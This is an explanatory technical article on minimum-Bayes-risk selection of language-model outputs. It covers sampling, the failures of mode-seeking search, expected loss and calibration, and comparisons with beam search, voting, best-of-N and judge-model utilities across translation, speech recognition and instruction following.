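# Minimum-Bayes-risk selection of language-model outputs, and marking the spans a model should not commit to

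## Language models, samples and expected loss

Minimum-Bayes-risk (MBR) selection chooses one output from the many that a language model could produce for the same request. A program draws several outputs at random, treats each in turn as if it were the right answer, and returns the output that does least badly on average. In statistics, "Bayes risk" means expected loss, which is how bad a choice would be on average across everything that might be true, weighted by likelihood. The same averaging works on parts of an output. Suppose a model drafts a reply with a date in it, and half of the replies it might have written give a different date. A program can keep the draft but mark the date as uncertain, so the reader knows to check it.

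The two questions are which output to return, and which parts of it to assert and which to hand to the user for checking. Both depend on the language model's probabilities and on a rule for turning probabilities and losses into a decision.

### Tokens, samples and temperature

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text such as words, fragments of words and punctuation marks, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. A token's generation probability is the probability the model assigned it, given the text before it. A special token ends the output.

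Multiplying the generation probabilities of all its tokens gives the probability of a whole output. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for an output of $n$ tokens, $y_t$ for its token number $t$ and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before that one:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

The probability of an output is the product of its tokens' generation probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 make an output with probability 0.36. This product shrinks quickly with length. Twenty tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.12, and a hundred give about one in 38,000. A tiny probability for a long answer does not show that the model is uncertain about the content, because there are usually many ways to word the same thing.

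A sample is one complete output drawn at random from the model. To draw one, a program picks the first token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the model again to get probabilities for the next token, and repeats until it picks the end token. Outputs tend to appear among the samples in proportion to their probabilities, so a large set of samples approximates the model's whole distribution.

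Many systems adjust the probabilities before each draw with a setting called temperature. At temperature $\tau$, the program raises each token's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.5 changes them to roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and 2 changes them to roughly 47%, 33% and 19%. Low temperatures concentrate the draws on likely tokens, so the samples no longer reflect how uncertain the model was.

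### Searching for the most probable output

A program can try to find the mode, the single most probable output, instead of drawing one at random. This is called maximum-a-posteriori (MAP) decoding. There are too many possible outputs to try them all. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) point out in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* that a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more 20-token outputs than there are atoms in the observable universe.

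Greedy search takes the most probable token at every step, so it can miss a more probable output that starts with a less probable token. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy search takes A and ends with an output of probability 0.18, while the best output starting with B has probability 0.36. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several unfinished outputs at once. At each step, it extends each one by every possible token and keeps only the most probable few, such as ten, stopping when the best one is complete. In this example, a beam of two would have found the output starting with B.

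Neither method is sure to reach the mode, and nobody knew how often they missed it until Stahlberg and Byrne ran an exact search. Each new token multiplies an output's probability by a number below 1, so the search can drop an unfinished output as soon as its probability falls below that of the best complete output found so far. They ran the search on 2,169 English sentences with a neural system that translated into German. The table gives their results. BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

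| Search method | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam of 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, consisting only of the end token. This was nearly always true for source sentences of more than 40 tokens. The usual search methods did well because they failed to find the most probable translation.

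Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argued that the search for the mode was more at fault than the model. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence from systems translating between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. On text like the training data, the distinct translations in those samples covered an average of 16.4% to 57.8% of the probability, depending on the languages. On other test text in Nepali and Sinhala, they covered less than 1%. When an empty translation appeared at all, it appeared about once in the 1,000 samples.

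An output that rare can still be the mode. Suppose 10,000 good translations each have probability 0.00009 and the empty translation has probability 0.001. Nine samples in ten will be good translations, but the empty one is more than ten times as probable as any single good translation.

Some researchers have not given up on searching for the mode. Yoshida and Goyal (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, searched for the most probable output of a given length and found it more fluent and more on topic than the unrestricted mode. They also found that various kinds of degenerate modes persisted in LLaMA-7B, a general language model with 7 billion parameters. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis, accepts that one should judge a model by its whole distribution, but examines what causes bad modes and whether mode-seeking methods have some use despite them. However, when Stahlberg and Byrne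 divided each output's score by its length, exact search produced translations of about the right length but still scored slightly below ordinary beam search (36.4 against 37.0 BLEU, on the part of the test set where exact search was feasible).

All of these systems are small and old by the standards of 2026, and the share of empty modes may be different in current models. It already varied between systems in 2019, when the share for a larger translation model was 25.8%. But the example with 10,000 translations does not depend on these figures. When a good answer can be worded in many ways, the probability of one exact wording is a poor guide to its quality.

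Returning a single random sample does not solve the problem either. In Eikema and Aziz's experiments, single samples averaged 22.4 on METEOR, another score for closeness to a human translation, while beam search reached 28.6. When they used the human translation to pick the best of 30 samples, the score rose to 32.0. The samples therefore included good translations, but a practical system has to find them without a human translation to compare against.

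### Utility, loss and expected loss

Decision theory deals with choices of this kind, where the outcome depends on something the chooser does not know. It gives each possible outcome a utility, a number for how good it is. Loss is the negative of utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

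Suppose the chance of rain is 30%. Carrying an umbrella is a nuisance, with a loss of 2 whether or not it rains. Getting soaked without it has a loss of 10, and staying dry without it has a loss of 0.

| | Rain (30%) | No rain (70%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 2 | 2 | 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 2 = 2 |
| Leave it at home | 10 | 0 | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3 |

Taking the umbrella is the better choice, even though the day will probably be dry and leaving it would then have been better. A walker who treats the most likely weather as certain will leave the umbrella behind and, over many such days, lose an average of 3 per walk instead of 2. With these losses, taking the umbrella is better whenever the chance of rain is above 20%.

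The mismatch can run the other way. In one version of the encyclopedia's example rain is likelier than not, at 60%, and leaving the umbrella is still best, because getting wet is only mildly unpleasant there and free hands are worth a lot. In another version the chance of rain and the order of preference among the three outcomes are the same, but the gaps between the utilities differ, and the advice flips. It is not enough to know which results are better than which; one also needs to know by how much. (Adding a constant to all the utilities, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes nothing.)

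Carried over to language models, the act is returning an output $y'$, and the unknown state of the world is the right answer $y$. The loss $L(y, y')$ is the cost of returning $y'$ when $y$ was wanted. The expected loss, or risk, of $y'$ is then

$$R(y') = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, L(y, y')$$

and MBR selection returns the output for which $R$ is smallest. The sum runs over every possible output, so in practice programs estimate it from samples.

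Choosing the mode is a special case of minimising expected loss. It corresponds to a loss of 0 if the output matches the right answer exactly and 1 otherwise. The expected loss of an output is then 1 minus its probability, so the mode minimises it. Under this loss, a translation with one misplaced comma scores no better than an empty page. Scoring outputs this way may be reasonable for a multiple-choice question, but it is not for a letter or a summary.

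### Calibration

The umbrella calculation depends on the 30% being accurate. Probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that it rains on about 30 in 100 of the days with a 30% forecast. If it rained on only 10 in 100 of those days, the true expected loss of leaving the umbrella would be 1, and the walker who trusted the forecast would be carrying it needlessly. A forecast can also be calibrated without helping anyone tell a wet day from a dry one. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announced 30% every morning would be perfectly calibrated.

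A language model assigns probabilities to outputs, and several outputs can express the same answer. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give "Canberra" 0.35, "It is Canberra." 0.30 and "The capital is Canberra." 0.25. The shared answer has a probability of 0.90, although no single output has more than 0.35. If the model is calibrated about answers, then, for example, answers with a total probability of 0.90 are right 90% of the time. The formula for $R$ does not guarantee this. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, observe that MBR selection assumes the model's distribution is a good substitute for the true one, and that few researchers have examined this assumption. To address the problem, they average over several versions of a model, which often gives better-calibrated probabilities than any one version.

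### From speech recognition to neural models

The rule of choosing the option with the lowest expected loss comes from statistical decision theory and was in textbooks by the 1970s. It reached language technology through speech recognition. Recognisers returned the most probable sentence, but engineers scored them by counting wrong words, and the most probable sentence may not have the lowest expected word error. Stolcke, Konig and Weintraub (1997), in *Explicit Word Error Minimization in N-best List Rescoring*, chose transcriptions by expected word error. Goel and Byrne (1999), in *Task dependent loss functions in speech recognition*, let the loss be whatever measure mattered for the task, and in a 2000 paper they developed the approach under the name minimum-Bayes-risk speech recognition.

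*Finding consensus in speech recognition* (Mangu, Brill and Stolcke) gives an example in which the most probable sentence is not the one with the lowest expected word error. A speaker said "I'm doing fine". The recogniser's most probable sentence was "I do inside", at 0.16, with every word wrong. "By doing fine" had a probability of only 0.11, but each of its words also appeared in other likely sentences. Adding up the probabilities of those sentences gave 0.45 for "by", 0.49 for "doing" and 0.28 for "fine", so the expected number of correct words was 1.22, against 0.79 for "I do inside". Choosing by expected word error therefore gave "by doing fine", with one word wrong.

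Kumar and Byrne (2004), in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*, brought the method to translation and described it as choosing a consensus translation, the one closest on average to all the likely ones. Their gains were modest. On Chinese news stories, BLEU rose from 31.2 to 31.5, which was within the margin of error they reported. They compared the 1,000 translations their system ranked highest, rather than a random sample. Early work with neural translation systems likewise used outputs from beam search, which favours the region near the mode where the problems occur.

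In 2020, Eikema and Aziz switched to using random samples both as the outputs to choose from and as the stand-ins for the right answer. With only 30 samples per sentence, MBR selection beat beam search on the Nepali and Sinhala test sets, where training data were scarce (26.0 against 24.3 METEOR), but fell short on the German ones, where data were plentiful (34.4 against 37.1). Bertsch, Xie and colleagues showed in *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) that several popular ways of combining a language model's answers, devised without reference to this history, are special cases of MBR selection.

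## How minimum-Bayes-risk selection works

To run MBR selection, a program needs candidates, pseudo-references and a utility function. A candidate is an output the program may return. A pseudo-reference is a sample that stands in for the right answer. The utility $u(c, r)$ measures how good candidate $c$ would be if pseudo-reference $r$ were the right answer.

### The rule and its estimate

The candidate with the lowest expected loss is also the one with the highest expected utility. With $C$ for the set of candidates, the rule is

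$$c^* = \arg\max_{c \in C} \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, u(c, y)$$

where "arg max" means the candidate that makes the sum largest. To estimate the sum, a program draws $M$ pseudo-references $r_1, \dots, r_M$ from the model and takes an ordinary average:

$$\hat{U}(c) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} u(c, r_j)$$

The formula no longer includes the probabilities because a likely output is sampled more often and so already counts for more.

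In the simplest version, the same samples serve as candidates and as pseudo-references:

1. Draw $N$ outputs from the model.
2. Compare the first output with each of the others and average the utilities.
3. Do the same for every other output.
4. Return the output with the highest average.

It usually makes no difference whether the program also compares each output with itself, since every candidate would gain the same amount.

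Ideally, the average would use the true probability of each answer being right. Nobody knows those probabilities, so the estimate relies on two substitutions, which Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) write out in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. The first replaces the true probabilities with the model's, and the second approximates the model's probabilities with samples. Drawing more samples reduces the error from the second substitution but not from the first. Sakai and colleagues also point out that many utility functions are asymmetric, so $u(c, r)$ and $u(r, c)$ can differ. This is true of BLEU and of COMET, a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a translation.

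### A worked example

Suppose a model is summarising an email and has only four possible outputs. Output A is "The meeting is cancelled", and B, C and D are different ways of writing that the meeting has moved to Thursday. The utility is 1 for an exact match, 0.8 between any two of B, C and D, and 0.1 between A and any of the others.

| Candidate | Probability | Utility if A is right | If B is right | If C is right | If D is right | Expected utility |
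|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.26 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.642 |
| C | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.638 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.63 |

For B, the calculation is 0.30 × 0.1 + 0.26 × 1 + 0.24 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.642. A is the mode, but it comes last by a wide margin because 70% of the probability is on the meeting having moved. If B, C and D were equally probable, A would need a probability above 0.46 to win. (If the utility were 1 for any two outputs with the same meaning and 0 otherwise, the rule would amount to a majority vote.)

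A real program would have to work from samples. Suppose it draws ten and gets A three times, B twice, C three times and D twice. The estimates are then 0.37 for A, 0.63 for B, 0.65 for C and 0.63 for D, so the program returns C, although B's true expected utility is 0.004 higher. The program could also make the worse mistake of returning A. With ten samples, there is about a 15% chance of this, because it happens when A comes up at least five times. With 100 samples, the chance of returning A is below one in a thousand.

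### Why the mode of a translation model can be nearly arbitrary

In the example, the mode had a probability of 30%, but the translation systems that Eikema and Aziz studied in 2020 often had no translation that stood out. For between 41.5% and 87.3% of the sentences in their test sets, depending on the languages, all 1,000 samples were different. When probability is spread this thinly, the mode is only slightly more probable than many other translations, and a small change in the model could make a different one the mode. Eikema and Aziz therefore called the mode "essentially arbitrary".

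Beam search outputs were also rare among the samples. On the Nepali and Sinhala test sets, the beam search translation appeared in the 1,000 samples for only 4.8% to 8.4% of sentences. For English and German, it appeared for a little under half of sentences.

Eikema and Aziz nevertheless found that the samples matched human translations reasonably closely in length, words and word pairs, while beam search outputs were usually too short. The models had therefore learned a good deal about translation, but this showed in what the samples had in common rather than in the top-ranked translation.

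MBR selection uses what the samples share. If an empty translation appears once among 1,000 different samples, it is as frequent as each of the other 999, so counting cannot distinguish it from a good translation. But its utility measured against the other samples is close to zero, which puts it at the bottom of the ranking.

On the test sets, MBR selection sometimes beat beam search and sometimes lost to it, averaging 28.8 METEOR to beam search's 28.6. The comparison favoured MBR selection because METEOR was also the utility function it used to choose outputs. The results supported further study of sampling but did not show that it produced better translations.

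### Separate candidates and pseudo-references

Candidates and pseudo-references serve different purposes, so they need not be the same outputs. The candidates only need to include at least one very good output, even if the set is unrepresentative, but the pseudo-references have to be representative because their frequencies serve as the weights in the average.

A program can therefore take its candidates from a method that favours high quality, such as beam search, and draw its pseudo-references at random. Cheng and Vlachos (2023) did this in *Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Confidence-based Pruning*, with up to 256 candidates from beam search. If there is enough compute to add candidates or pseudo-references but not both, adding candidates seems to help more, according to later work by Eikema and Aziz that Jinnai and Ariu (2024) cite in *Hyperparameter-Free Approach for Faster Minimum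 Bayes Risk Decoding*.

Many researchers still use one set of samples both as the candidates and as the references for scoring them, but they restrict the sampling. In epsilon sampling, the program never picks a token whose probability is below a threshold such as 0.02. *Model-Based Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Text Generation* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2023) compared this with unrestricted sampling for German-to-English translation. With 256 samples, MBR selection reached 35.8 BLEU with epsilon sampling and 32.8 without it. With four samples, the scores were 31.3 and 24.3.

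This result is hard to reconcile with the theory, which treats the model's own probabilities as the right weights. Very unlikely tokens are often mistakes, so leaving them out probably improves the candidates, and that may outweigh the harm of making the pseudo-references less representative. The experiment cannot show whether this explanation is right because it used the same samples as both candidates and pseudo-references.

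The program can only return one of the candidates, whatever their source, because it cannot average several texts into a better one. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, a 2026 paper, avoids this limit for answers with a simpler structure, where a program can often compute the best answer directly. Suppose a model's three sampled estimates of a quantity are 10, 12 and 20, and the loss is the squared error. The answer with the lowest expected loss is their mean, 14, which the model never produced.

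### Counting samples or weighting them by probability

The ordinary average gives each distinct text a weight equal to its share of the samples. However, a program that runs the model itself also knows the probability of every text it has drawn. Jinnai and colleagues proposed using these probabilities as the weights. With $D$ for the set of distinct texts among the samples, the estimate becomes

$$\hat{U}_{\text{model}}(c) = \frac{\sum_{r \in D} p(r \mid x)\, u(c, r)}{\sum_{r \in D} p(r \mid x)}$$

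They illustrate the difference with five samples that contain three distinct sentences, all meaning that it is no crime to tell the truth:

| Sentence begins | Model's probability | Times drawn | Weight by probability | Weight by counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "But telling ..." | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| "However, telling ..." | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| "But to tell ..." | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

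The first sentence is three times as probable as the second, but by chance the program drew each of them twice. Weighting by probability corrects for this. In the example with the meeting, it would give the exact expected utilities as soon as each of the four outputs had come up once, and the program would return B instead of C. Jinnai and colleagues proved that, among all ways of weighting the sampled texts, weighting by probability gives the distribution closest to the model's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

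Weighting sampled texts by their probability is less attractive when there are many possible texts and few repeats among the samples. A text with a probability of 0.002 is then about twice as likely to be sampled as one with a probability of 0.001. If it also gets twice the weight, it counts about four times as much on average. This shifts the choice back towards the most probable texts, which tend to be short.

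The experiments fit this pattern. In translation from German and Russian into English, weighting by probability beat counting in 43 of 56 settings, and a version that corrected for length beat it in 47. On one set of news summaries, the uncorrected version scored slightly worse than counting and chose summaries averaging 78% of the length of the human ones, compared with 87% for counting. It did much worse than counting on restaurant descriptions (16.1 against 22.3 BLEU with 64 samples), where the length correction recovered nearly all of the loss.

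Counting also has a practical advantage. It needs only the texts, so it works with commercial models whose providers do not reveal probabilities.

### How quickly the error shrinks

The error of an average falls with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. The smaller the gap between two candidates, the more samples it takes to tell them apart. In the meeting example, about 30 samples make the gap between A and B twice its standard error. Reaching the same ratio for B and C takes about 5,000 samples, but confusing those two does almost no harm.

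Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, proved a result of this kind for the whole procedure. They measure its error as regret: the expected utility of the best possible output minus that of the output the program returns, with both averages taken over the answers that people would give. For $n$ samples and any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the following holds with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$:

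$$\text{Regret} \le 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{36\sqrt{d \log d}}{n} + 2\,W(P_{\text{human}}, P_{\text{model}})$$

The first term shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the second shrinks faster. The third does not depend on $n$, so more samples cannot make up for a model whose probabilities are far from the human ones. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total change needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving probability between similar texts counts as a small change.

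The proof assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that the utility of two texts is the inner product of their embeddings, which are lists of $d$ numbers that represent the texts. The inner product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Some common similarity measures are inner products of this kind, but COMET is not. The proof also assumes that $d$ is at least 4 and that the same random samples serve as both candidates and pseudo-references. It does not cover epsilon sampling.

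The bound is too loose for choosing the number of samples. With 64 samples, $d = 4$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the first two terms add up to about 1.9, although regret can never exceed 1. With $d = 384$, a common size for small embedding models, it takes more than 1,900 samples to bring that sum below 1. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the bound to be tight. It is useful instead for showing how fast the error shrinks and which part of it remains.

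### The cost, and two ways to cut it

When the same $N$ samples serve as both candidates and references, the program makes $N(N-1)$ comparisons, which is 4,032 for 64 samples and more than a million for 1,024. Counting shared words is quick, but many of the better utility functions are neural networks, and comparing the samples with them can take longer than generating the text.

One remedy is to drop weak candidates early. Cheng and Vlachos first compare every candidate with only a few pseudo-references, such as eight, and note which candidate leads on average. To estimate how the averages could vary with the pseudo-references drawn, they resample those pseudo-references 500 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the averages without making new comparisons. They drop any candidate that matches or beats the leader in at most 1% of the resamples. They then double the number of pseudo-references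 and repeat the process until one candidate remains or they reach 256 pseudo-references.

For translation from German to English with COMET, pruning reduced the number of comparisons from 65,082 to 3,831 without changing the average score. The program returned the same translation as the full calculation 85% of the time. Where the two differed, bilingual readers preferred the full calculation in 48 of 125 ratings and the pruned one in 42, with 35 ties. Running time fell by less, from 398 to 211 seconds for 100 sentences, because the program still had to generate the samples and compute their embeddings. Beam search took 27 seconds.

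Jinnai and Ariu let the user set the number of comparisons in advance. Their program divides these comparisons among rounds and drops the worse half of the remaining candidates in each round. It ran roughly four to eight times faster than the full calculation, with a marginal loss of quality.

The other remedy is to merge the pseudo-references. COMET turns texts into embeddings before comparing them, so a program can average the embeddings of all the pseudo-references and compare each candidate with that average. The number of comparisons then grows in proportion to $N$ instead of $N^2$. Vamvas and Sennrich (2024), in *Linear-time Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Reference Aggregation*, tested this with 1,024 samples per sentence on translation between English and German or Russian. They scored the results with BLEURT, another neural measure of translation quality, which was not used in the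 selection.

| Method | Seconds per sentence | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.2 | 73.2 |
| MBR, all comparisons | 27.9 | 74.9 |
| MBR, merged pseudo-references | 5.9 | 74.7 |
| MBR, merged to pick 20 finalists, then all comparisons | 6.3 | 74.9 |

Merging kept about 85% of the gain over beam search and cut the total time by 79%. It was still about 30 times slower than beam search because nearly all the remaining time went into generating the samples. Merging averages the representations of texts, so it requires a utility function that represents each text separately. BLEURT does not, because it reads the candidate and the reference together. Developers can also avoid the extra computation at the time of use by training a model on its own MBR choices.

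### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection also draws $N$ samples and returns one of them, but it relies on an outside judge. The judge is a reward model, a network trained on people's preferences between answers to give any answer a score. With $R(x, c)$ for the score of candidate $c$, the rule is

$$c^* = \arg\max_{c \in C} R(x, c)$$

Best-of-N uses a reward model to score each sample on its own, so 64 samples need 64 scores instead of the 4,032 comparisons that MBR selection makes. It can also select an answer that is unlike all the others. If 63 samples share a mistake and one is correct, a good reward model can pick out the correct one, whereas MBR selection will almost certainly reject it.

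With more samples, best-of-N is more likely to select an output that the reward model has scored too highly, a problem known as reward hacking. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, cite an experiment in which 25% of the preference labels were noisy and best-of-N got worse beyond 16 samples. In their own test, with a reward model trained on little data, best-of-N got worse beyond 32.

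They therefore combined the two rules by adding the average utility to the reward, with a weight $\beta$:

$$c^* = \arg\max_{c \in C} \left[ R(x, c) + \beta\, \hat{U}(c) \right]$$

Suppose a reward model scores the four summaries of the email at 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B, 0.7 for C and 0.5 for D. Best-of-N returns A, and MBR selection returns B. With $\beta = 1$ and the exact expected utilities, the totals are 1.27, 1.242, 1.338 and 1.13, so the combined rule returns C.

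In tests with up to 128 samples per request, the combined rule beat both best-of-N and MBR selection in most settings. The reward models used for selection were weak, with rank correlations of only 0.32 to 0.40 with the stronger reward model used as the judge. The best value of $\beta$ ranged from 0.05 to 20 depending on the reward model and the data, but about ten examples were enough to find a good one. No people judged the answers, so the evidence that the rule gives some protection against a weak reward model depends on the stronger model's scores.

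### Does sampling beat beam search in speech recognition?

Speech recognition is a hard test for MBR selection because the mode should already be a good choice. A recording usually has one correct transcript, so few alternative wordings split the probability. *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks* (Jinnai, 2025; published in a journal in May 2026) compared MBR selection with searching for the mode, using BLEU as the utility function. It tested current recognisers, most of them versions of Whisper, OpenAI's openly available speech model.

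The table gives word error rates on 2,620 recordings of people reading English aloud. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken. The beam search column shows the best result from beam widths of 1, 5 and 20.

| Model | Beam search | MBR, 4 samples | MBR, 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 6.7% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Whisper medium | 5.9% | 4.4% | 4.0% |
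| Whisper large | 3.6% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| Distilled Whisper | 3.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| S2T small | 4.2% | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| SeamlessM4T large | 3.5% | 4.0% | 3.4% |

Four samples were enough to beat beam search with the Whisper models, but with the other two models four samples did worse and 64 roughly matched it. The advantage may therefore come partly from how Whisper behaves under beam search. Jinnai writes that beam width made no difference for the Whisper models, but the reported error rates for Whisper medium are 8.7%, 7.8% and 5.9% at the three widths. Part of the gain on the smaller models may come from an unstable beam search baseline.

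MBR selection also helped Whisper large in other conditions. With background noise as loud as the speech, it lowered the error rate on read English from 8.1% to 5.7%. In a test without added noise, it lowered the error rate in all seven other languages, from 18.0% to 14.2% in Hindi but only from 36.6% to 35.4% in Thai.

Jinnai also compared MBR selection with two methods that use an outside model to choose among the same 64 samples. On a set of 1,000 recordings, the two methods had error rates of 7.3% and 4.3%, compared with 4.2% for beam search and 3.3% for MBR selection. Using the correct transcript to choose the best sample would have given 1.3%, so MBR selection left many better transcripts unused.

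MBR selection took 2.5 seconds per recording with four samples and 30 seconds with 64, compared with 0.9 seconds for beam search with a width of 1. The code was not optimised, and most of the time went into computing BLEU. Starting with a few samples and doubling the number until the choice stops changing can save time. Sampling doesn't help when a model's probability is so concentrated on one output that every sample is the same, as happened with Wav2Vec 2.0, a recogniser of a different design.

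MBR selection did much worse than beam search on recordings of meetings with added noise, with an error rate of 56.8% against 38.0%. Many of these recordings contain only a word or two, such as "yeah" or "hmm", and the extra errors were concentrated in utterances of fewer than six words. If one sample is "yeah" and another is "yes", they have no overlap under BLEU. All the candidates can then get the same score, so MBR selection has no basis for choosing among them.

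## The choice of similarity measure

MBR selection returns the candidate that is most similar to the other samples on average, so the result depends on the similarity measure. Suppose someone asks a model which day a meeting is on and draws five samples. Two are "The meeting is on Tuesday". The others are "They moved it to Thursday", "Expect everyone Thursday instead" and "Thursday, same room". The table gives each sample's average utility against the other four under three utility functions. Word overlap is twice the number of shared words, divided by the total number of words in the two texts.

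| Candidate | Same text | Word overlap | Same day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meeting is on Tuesday (twice) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| They moved it to Thursday | 0 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Expect everyone Thursday instead | 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Thursday, same room | 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

Three samples in five give Thursday, but the first two utility functions select Tuesday because the Tuesday samples happen to share their wording.

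### Exact match and voting

With exact match as the utility, the program returns the most frequent text, an estimate of the mode. The rule becomes much more useful when the program compares only the final answers. With $a(c)$ for the final answer in output $c$, the utility is

$$u(c, r) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a(c) = a(r) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is self-consistency, or majority voting. The model writes out its reasoning before each answer, and the program ignores the reasoning and returns the most frequent answer. Bertsch and colleagues point out that the link to MBR selection explains why voting works better with random samples than with beam search outputs. The votes serve as pseudo-references, which need to be representative.

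The right answer can win a vote without a majority. Suppose a model gets a sum right 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% evenly over 14 wrong answers. Each wrong answer then has a probability of 5%, so with enough samples the right one almost always gets the most votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites an early result with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Voting over 40 samples raised its accuracy on school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

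Newer models solve such problems in one attempt, so voting adds less. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that the gains on modern models level off early and that accuracy sometimes falls with many samples.

Voting also needs a short answer that a program can extract and compare. Letters and summaries have no such answer, so comparing them requires a measure that gives partial credit.

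### Measures that give partial credit

Word-overlap measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and phrases. BERTScore uses contextual embeddings to match each token in one text with the most similar token in the other, so synonyms can raise the score. A program can also embed each text as a whole and compare the two embeddings. COMET and BLEURT are metrics trained to predict human ratings. A judge model is a language model that reads the request, a candidate and a reference, and scores the candidate.

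The weaknesses of a measure carry over to the outputs selected with it. Bertsch and colleagues cite studies in which selection with BLEU favoured short sentences, and selection with COMET led to more errors in names and numbers. COMET is not very sensitive to such errors, so a fluent translation with the wrong date can get the highest score.

### A judge model as the utility function

Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, tested judge models on general requests such as giving advice, explaining something or writing a story. They used five Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and drew 30 samples per request at a temperature of 0.3. Their main judge was Prometheus 2, an open 7-billion-parameter model trained to grade answers from 1 to 5. Prometheus can also grade an answer without a reference, so they could compare MBR and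 best-of-N selection using the same judge.

OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the answers on two benchmarks. For the 805 requests of AlpacaEval 2.0, it compared each answer with one from GPT-4, and the score is the percentage of wins, adjusted for length. For the 80 two-part conversations of MT-Bench, it graded each answer from 1 to 10. The table shows the change from greedy search, averaged over the five models.

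| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 (points) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | −0.5 | −0.09 |
| Longest sample | −3.5 | −0.04 |
| Best-of-N with Prometheus | +1.7 | +0.13 |
| MBR with ROUGE | +1.3 | +0.11 |
| MBR with BERTScore | +1.5 | +0.08 |
| MBR with an embedding model | −1.4 | +0.03 |
| MBR with Prometheus | +3.6 | +0.28 |

With Prometheus as the utility function, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 won 23.4% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, slightly more than the 70-billion-parameter version with greedy search (22.8%). The gains were largest on writing tasks and smaller on reasoning tasks. The embedding model's poor result may not apply to all such models, since another that Wu and colleagues tried on two of the Llama models improved on greedy search by 1.6 points.

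MBR selection also beat best-of-N with each of the other five judges tested. The difference was largest for Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, which raised the MT-Bench score by 0.41 as an MBR judge and by only 0.06 as a best-of-N judge. Wu and colleagues suggest that MBR selection does better because judge models are more accurate when they have a reference to compare against, even if it is only another sample, and because averaging over many comparisons evens out their mistakes.

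This doesn't show that MBR selection is better than best-of-N in general. Best-of-N with Starling, a dedicated reward model of about the same size as Prometheus, raised the MT-Bench score by 0.34, slightly more than MBR selection with Prometheus. Reward models like Starling cannot compare an answer with a reference, so Wu and colleagues could not test the two methods with the same reward model.

Four volunteers also judged 60 pairs of answers from the largest Llama 2 model. They chose the MBR answer 18 times and the greedy one 10 times, with 32 draws. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance.

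### Training on the selected outputs

Using a judge this way takes a lot of computation, because comparing 30 samples requires 870 runs of a language model. Wu and colleagues therefore trained models to produce the kind of answer this method selects directly. They started with versions of Llama 2 that they had fine-tuned on 3,000 conversations. For each of 3,000 new requests, they drew 12 samples and paired the one with the highest average utility with the one with the lowest. They then applied direct preference optimisation, which makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. They repeated the process twice with new requests.

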